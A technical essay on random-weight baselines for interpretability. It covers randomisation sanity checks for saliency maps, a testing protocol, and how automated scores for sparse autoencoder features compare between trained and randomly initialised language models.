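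Methods that multiply by the input have a different problem on MNIST, because black pixels score exactly zero. If 80% of the pixels are black, at least 80% of the scores fall in one bin. Even if the rest were spread evenly over the other 99 bins, the entropy would be only 1.42, or 31% of the maximum for 100 bins. This limit applies to both networks' maps because it comes from the black background.

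The plain gradient can't reach the maximum entropy either. Hedström and colleagues plotted a theoretical limit for random scores, which no method reached. They drew their random control scores from a uniform distribution, which fills all the bins about equally. But the gradient of a wide random network is close to Gaussian noise, which puts most scores in the middle bins. For a map of 224 × 224 pixels with 100 bins spread over its range, Gaussian noise reaches about 84% of the maximum entropy, so falling short of the limit is not evidence that a method is unfaithful.

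The result is also sensitive to outliers if the bins span the range from a map's lowest score to its highest. A single extreme pixel stretches the range, which pushes the other scores into a few bins and lowers the entropy. Hedström and colleagues similarly object to scaling maps by their minimum and maximum, because these values vary so much.

Some of their own results contradict the assumption. The random control should have a q of about 0, because its scores are equally random before and after randomisation. Yet in some experiments ε-LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below it. If the ranking follows the average q, the random network's maps in those cases were on average slightly less complex than the trained network's.

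Other maps stay similar to the original even at full randomisation. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) ran the cascade on a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. At full randomisation, a version of LRP-αβ still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map, the highest of the methods tested. On VGG-16, ε-LRP had a correlation of 0.341.

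The paper also measured whether the calculation behind the map had changed. It describes a saliency method as a set of random paths from the output back to the input, and computes the distance between the paths of the trained and randomised networks. This distance is 0 if the paths have the same probabilities and 1 if the networks share no paths. From the first randomised layer on, the paths differed greatly, and the distance levelled off near its value for two fully random networks. The paper concludes that the calculation had changed but the map did not show it. It accepts that the method still fails at the level of the map, which is the level that matters to someone who sees only the map.

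### Comparing random networks with one another

*Playing the Network Backward* uses a pair of random networks as its reference, and the same idea works for ordinary similarity scores. The experimenter draws several fully random networks and compares their maps for the same image. A high similarity shows that the draw of weights has little effect on the maps, and that the image, the architecture or the method determines most of what they show.

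This comparison also provides a check on the randomisation. We centre each map on zero and scale it to length 1, so that the correlation between two maps is their dot product. Let t be the trained network's map and m the average of the random networks' maps over all draws. The average correlation between the trained map and a random one is t · m, which can't exceed ‖m‖. The average correlation between two independent random maps is ‖m‖². Therefore

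average trained–random correlation ≤ √(average random–random correlation).

The same limit applies to rank correlations if we replace the scores with their ranks. A trained–random correlation of 0.30 requires an average correlation of at least 0.09 between the random maps. If that average is only 0.01, the limit is 0.10, so 0.30 is too high for independent draws. If the excess is too large to be chance, the random network probably still contains some learned weights, for instance in batch normalisation, or reuses the trained network's initial values.

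### A protocol

1. Draw the random weights with several seeds. If the similarity varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of ten draws has a standard error of 0.06. Report the spread as well as the average.

2. State the initialisation: the distribution, its standard deviation for each layer, and the treatment of biases and batch normalisation. Don't reuse the seed from before training.

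3. Compare signed maps. Hedström and colleagues divide each map by the square root of its mean squared score, which preserves the signs and depends less on extreme pixels than scaling by the minimum and maximum does. They take absolute values only for methods whose sign they consider uninformative, and keep only positive scores for Grad-CAM. Any such exception belongs in the report of the results.

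4. Run the top-down cascade and independent-layer randomisation. For a network with 17 blocks, the two procedures need 33 different randomised networks per seed, because they share the one with only the top block random. Ten seeds make 330 maps per image, and averaging over 50 noisy copies would make that 16,500. A bottom-up cascade is a useful addition if the experimenter also compares consecutive steps.

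5. Record how much the output changes each time, preferably by covering parts of the image and comparing the effects in the two networks.

6. Continue the cascade to full randomisation and compare the random networks' maps with each other as well as with the trained network's map.

7. Compare the trained map with a map of pure noise, prepared in the same way. For a method that multiplies by the input, multiply the noise by the input too. Also compare the trained network's maps for two almost identical copies of the image. The noise shows how low the similarity can be expected to fall, and the near-identical copies show how high it is when nothing important has changed.

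8. Read the result as a yes or no: did randomisation change the map? The answer is yes if the similarity is clearly lower than for the near-identical copies, and no if it is about the same. If the near-identical copies themselves score no higher than noise, the test can't give an answer.

Whether randomisation appears to change a saliency map can depend on the similarity score. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, SplitLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG correlation of about 0.99 with the originals, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. Randomisation had therefore changed the size of the pixel scores but hardly changed which pixels ranked highest. An experimenter who cares about the ranking should count these maps as unchanged, and should choose the similarity score before seeing the results.

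Passing a randomisation test keeps a method in consideration but doesn't show that it is better than another method that also passes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats both weight randomisation and random labels as necessary checks, and notes that a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

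## Random-weight baselines for language models

Researchers who study language models have found the same baseline problem as with saliency maps. Descriptions that one popular method gives of what a model represents score about as well for a model with random weights as for a trained one. Either the score is insensitive to training, or the random network keeps enough information about its input to produce a similar score.

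Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Each layer computes an update for each token from its numbers and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to a running total called the residual stream. This works like the skip connections in a ResNet, except that one path runs through every layer. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

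A sparse autoencoder represents the residual stream at one layer as a few active features. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers z_j, nearly all zero. Its decoder gives each feature a direction d_j and reconstructs x as Σ z_j d_j. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. There are too many features to inspect by hand, so a second language model describes each one from the passages that activate it most, and a further automatic step scores the description.

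### Trained and random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 features active at a time. They compared five versions of each model.

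| Version | Weights in the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Values from before training | Values from before training |
| Re-randomised, all | Noise with each trained matrix's mean and variance | Noise of the same kind |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Noise with each trained matrix's mean and variance | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | New noise each time a token occurs |

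Llama 3.1 70B, another language model, described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. It was then given passages with some tokens highlighted and predicted, using only the description, whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that a correctly highlighted example ranks above an incorrectly highlighted one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The three random versions scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise control, at every model size. Heap and colleagues report the scores mainly as curves, but they also published examples from the largest model. In these, sixteen features of the trained version scored between 0.63 and 0.99, averaging 0.85, and four features from the lower layers of the control scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

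The control scores near chance even though every layer has trained weights, while a fully random model that always gives a token the same embedding scores well. The score therefore depends much more on consistent embeddings than on whether the layers have learned anything.

The score for feature descriptions is also insensitive to some faults in the autoencoder. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues tried autoencoders with only twice as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, and four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their descriptions scored about the same.

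Unlike in the saliency test, the trained and random models can have entirely different features here and still get the same average score. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with the score than with the autoencoder.

### Kept embeddings and trained lower layers

The version with trained embeddings resembles a top-down cascade stopped just before it randomises the embeddings. In the notation g(φ(x), θ_R), φ is the embedding table and g contains the random layers. Heap and colleagues also kept the trained unembedding, which a cascade would have randomised first. This can't affect the autoencoder's features, because the unembedding comes after the residual stream.

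An embedding table retains less function than the lower layers of an image classifier. It processes each token without context, so "bank" gets the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. But trained embeddings tend to place related words near each other, and the residual stream carries them past every random layer. An autoencoder could therefore find a feature for several related words without any contribution from the layers above the table.

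Randomising the embeddings as well didn't lower the high scores substantially, as it should have if this retained function explained them. Binder and colleagues' objection to the cascade therefore can't account for the result. The Step 0 version is stricter still, because it doesn't keep even the average size of the trained weights. But all three random versions keep the tokeniser, which splits the text, and a fixed vector for each token.

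That may be enough for a high score. In the largest model, the stream has 4,096 numbers, so the autoencoder has 262,144 features for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, or roughly five per token. In the smallest model, the autoencoder has 32,768 features, fewer than one per token. This fits the finding that scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that features become more specific as the autoencoder grows.

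### Does a random network keep sparse structure or create it?

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why activations in a random transformer can be rewritten as a few features. The input may already have this structure, which random weights preserve, or the random network may strengthen or create it.

For a single random matrix W, preservation follows from algebra. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a sparse list of feature strengths, the columns of D are the feature directions, and ε is a little noise. Then

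Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The same sparse z describes the output, with new directions WD. For example, three features in two dimensions could have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only the third is active, with strength 2, the input is (1.2, 1.6). If W has rows (1, −2) and (0.5, 1), the output is (−2, 2.2), which is still the third feature with strength 2, but in its new direction, (−1, 1.1).

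A ReLU complicates this when several features are active. With the same matrix, the first two features on their own give (1, 0.5) and (−2, 1), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). When both features are active, the ReLU acts on the sum (−1, 1.5) and gives (0, 1.5), which differs from the sum of the two separate outputs, (1, 1.5). A ReLU layer without biases preserves single features exactly but can distort combinations, so an experiment is needed to find out how well a real network preserves features.

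Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a random two-layer network. As a control they used Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. They trained autoencoders on the inputs and on the outputs, and measured how few active features could reconstruct a given share of the variance.

Before passing through the random network, the artificial data needed far less feature activity than the noise. Afterwards, the gap was much smaller, and the outputs could be described fairly sparsely whichever input had produced them, which supports the second explanation. The same thing happened with GloVe word vectors, a standard set of trained word embeddings. They were somewhat easier to describe sparsely than matching noise, and both became easier to describe this way after passing through the random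 network.

The experiment does not show which effect is stronger in a random transformer. The toy network has no attention step to combine tokens and no residual stream to carry the input past that step. The experiment also measures only sparsity, not whether anyone could describe the features. Sparse structure that a network makes from pure noise would be unrelated to words, so the information about tokens probably has to come from the input, even if the network makes the activations sparser.

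### Whether the score is wrong

Heap and colleagues' result could mean either that the score is defective because it fails to detect learning, or that the random model has real structure, which the score correctly reflects.

The examples support the second reading of what the score measures. In the Step 0 model, one feature at layer 12 was active on "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. In a model with every weight re-randomised, a feature at layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A description that named the token would predict such a feature's activations almost perfectly, and the high score would be correct.

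The first reading is right about how researchers use the score, because a high average doesn't show that the model learned to compute the features. A lookup table of random vectors can supply them. Heap and colleagues took the result, in the first version of their paper, as a sign that sparse autoencoders give limited insight into what a model has learned. In the latest version, they explicitly disclaim this conclusion and criticise only the use of average scores as evidence.

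In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter summarising other researchers' replies also accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring pipeline. The commenter wasn't surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

Feature complexity is one way to tell learned features from features of the input. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random models it was usually lower and didn't rise. In the examples from the largest trained model, two features at layer 0 had entropies of 0.01 and 0.05, and two at layer 28 had 0.42 and 0.48.

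High entropy combined with a high description score is better evidence of learning than high entropy alone, which the noise control also has. Heap and colleagues found features that were high on both measures in the trained model, whereas in the random models, descriptions generally got worse as entropy rose. One trained feature at layer 20, active on parts of celebrities' surnames, had an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90, while a control feature with an entropy of 0.61 scored 0.57.

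Entropy still misses some learned features. A feature that is active on "trainers" only when the word means shoes would have an entropy of zero, although the model must use context to tell the meanings apart. Replacing the surrounding words while keeping the token would show that the feature depends on context, whereas a feature that merely identifies the token should hardly change.

### Measuring more than the descriptions

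*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses several other measures to compare one layer of the trained one-billion-parameter Pythia model with the same layer at Step 0, when the weights are still random. Each autoencoder has about 16,000 features. The feature descriptions scored only slightly higher for the trained model. The trained model did much better in sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a handful of features to recognise, for example, a text's topic or language.

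A classifier that used the whole residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The random model's score is not very surprising, because *SAEBench* averages activations over all the tokens in a text. If each token has a fixed random vector, the average still reflects how often each word occurs, and word counts alone can often separate French from German or sports news from business news.

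Two further measures gave opposite results. The trained model did better on the first, which removes features linked to a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses, and checks whether accuracy recovers. The random model did better on the second, which removes the features for one class and checks whether only that class's classifier loses accuracy. *SAEBench* warns against reading much into the second result, because classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found both measures unreliable on several checks and advises against using either. Sparse probing is therefore the better evidence that training made a difference here.

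*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using the random network as a formal null hypothesis. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In the paper's similar example, a randomly initialised copy of BERT processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. According to the paper, these correlations were weak and unlikely to survive a correction for the number of comparisons. If 1,000 unrelated components are tested at the 5% level, about 50 will appear significant.

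The correction doesn't remove effects that are really present in a random network, such as the word counts. For those, the paper compares the trained network's result with those of random networks of the same design. With m random networks, of which b do at least as well as the trained one, the usual p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), so an experimenter needs at least 19 random networks to reach 0.05. In the paper's tests of probing, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

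The paper also lists baselines such as partly trained models and models with a single re-initialised block. Re-initialising one block amounts to independent-layer randomisation, and the residual stream creates the same difficulty as the skip connections in ResNet-34.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder, to test whether the autoencoder's own training matters. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, they let the decoder learn but required each of its directions to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

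The table shows their results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Chance performance in the probing columns is 0.50.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Restricted decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
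| Fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Descriptions of the restricted decoder's features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 after full training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders and that the usual measures can't establish that features are meaningful.

These numbers don't justify saying that the baselines "match" the trained autoencoder. The abstract uses different baselines for different measures, and no single baseline performs as well as the trained autoencoder on all of them. With five features, the restricted decoder's accuracy above chance is over a third lower than the trained autoencoder's. Across all the models and layers tested, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

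The baselines also contain more learned information than their names suggest. The fixed decoder in the table has directions sampled from a distribution fitted to the trained model's activations. When the directions were sampled uniformly instead, its score for one feature fell from 0.692 to 0.669.

The restricted decoder can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a decoder direction will almost certainly not reach a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary concept by chance, but a feature could be useful at 0.6. When they raised the minimum cosine to the starting point to 0.95, which still permits a cosine of 0.31 to a learned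 direction, the causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

The causal editing results matter because an effect on the output seems the most direct evidence that a model uses a feature. In this test, the experimenter replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language its people speak. The test doesn't work on a random language model, which hasn't learned where Paris is. It can therefore separate learned facts from structure in the input.

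The feature-swapping test can't show that the autoencoder found the right features, since even the fixed encoder scored 0.641. The experimenter trains a mask to choose which of the 73,728 features to swap, and with so many available, a workable set may exist in almost any dictionary. A stricter test would choose features by their descriptions, before seeing any effect on the output, and then check whether the output changes as expected from those descriptions.

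Probing has a similar weakness, because good accuracy can come from what the language model has learned, with little help from the autoencoder. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary directly from the unembedding matrix of Gemma 3-4B, without training an autoencoder. On four sets of texts, this dictionary kept 92% to 100% of a trained autoencoder's above-chance accuracy. The unembedding matrix is itself trained, so the result doesn't show that the language model's training is irrelevant.

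Artificial data allows a more direct check because the experimenter knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%. On Gemma, however, it had no such advantage over its random baselines.
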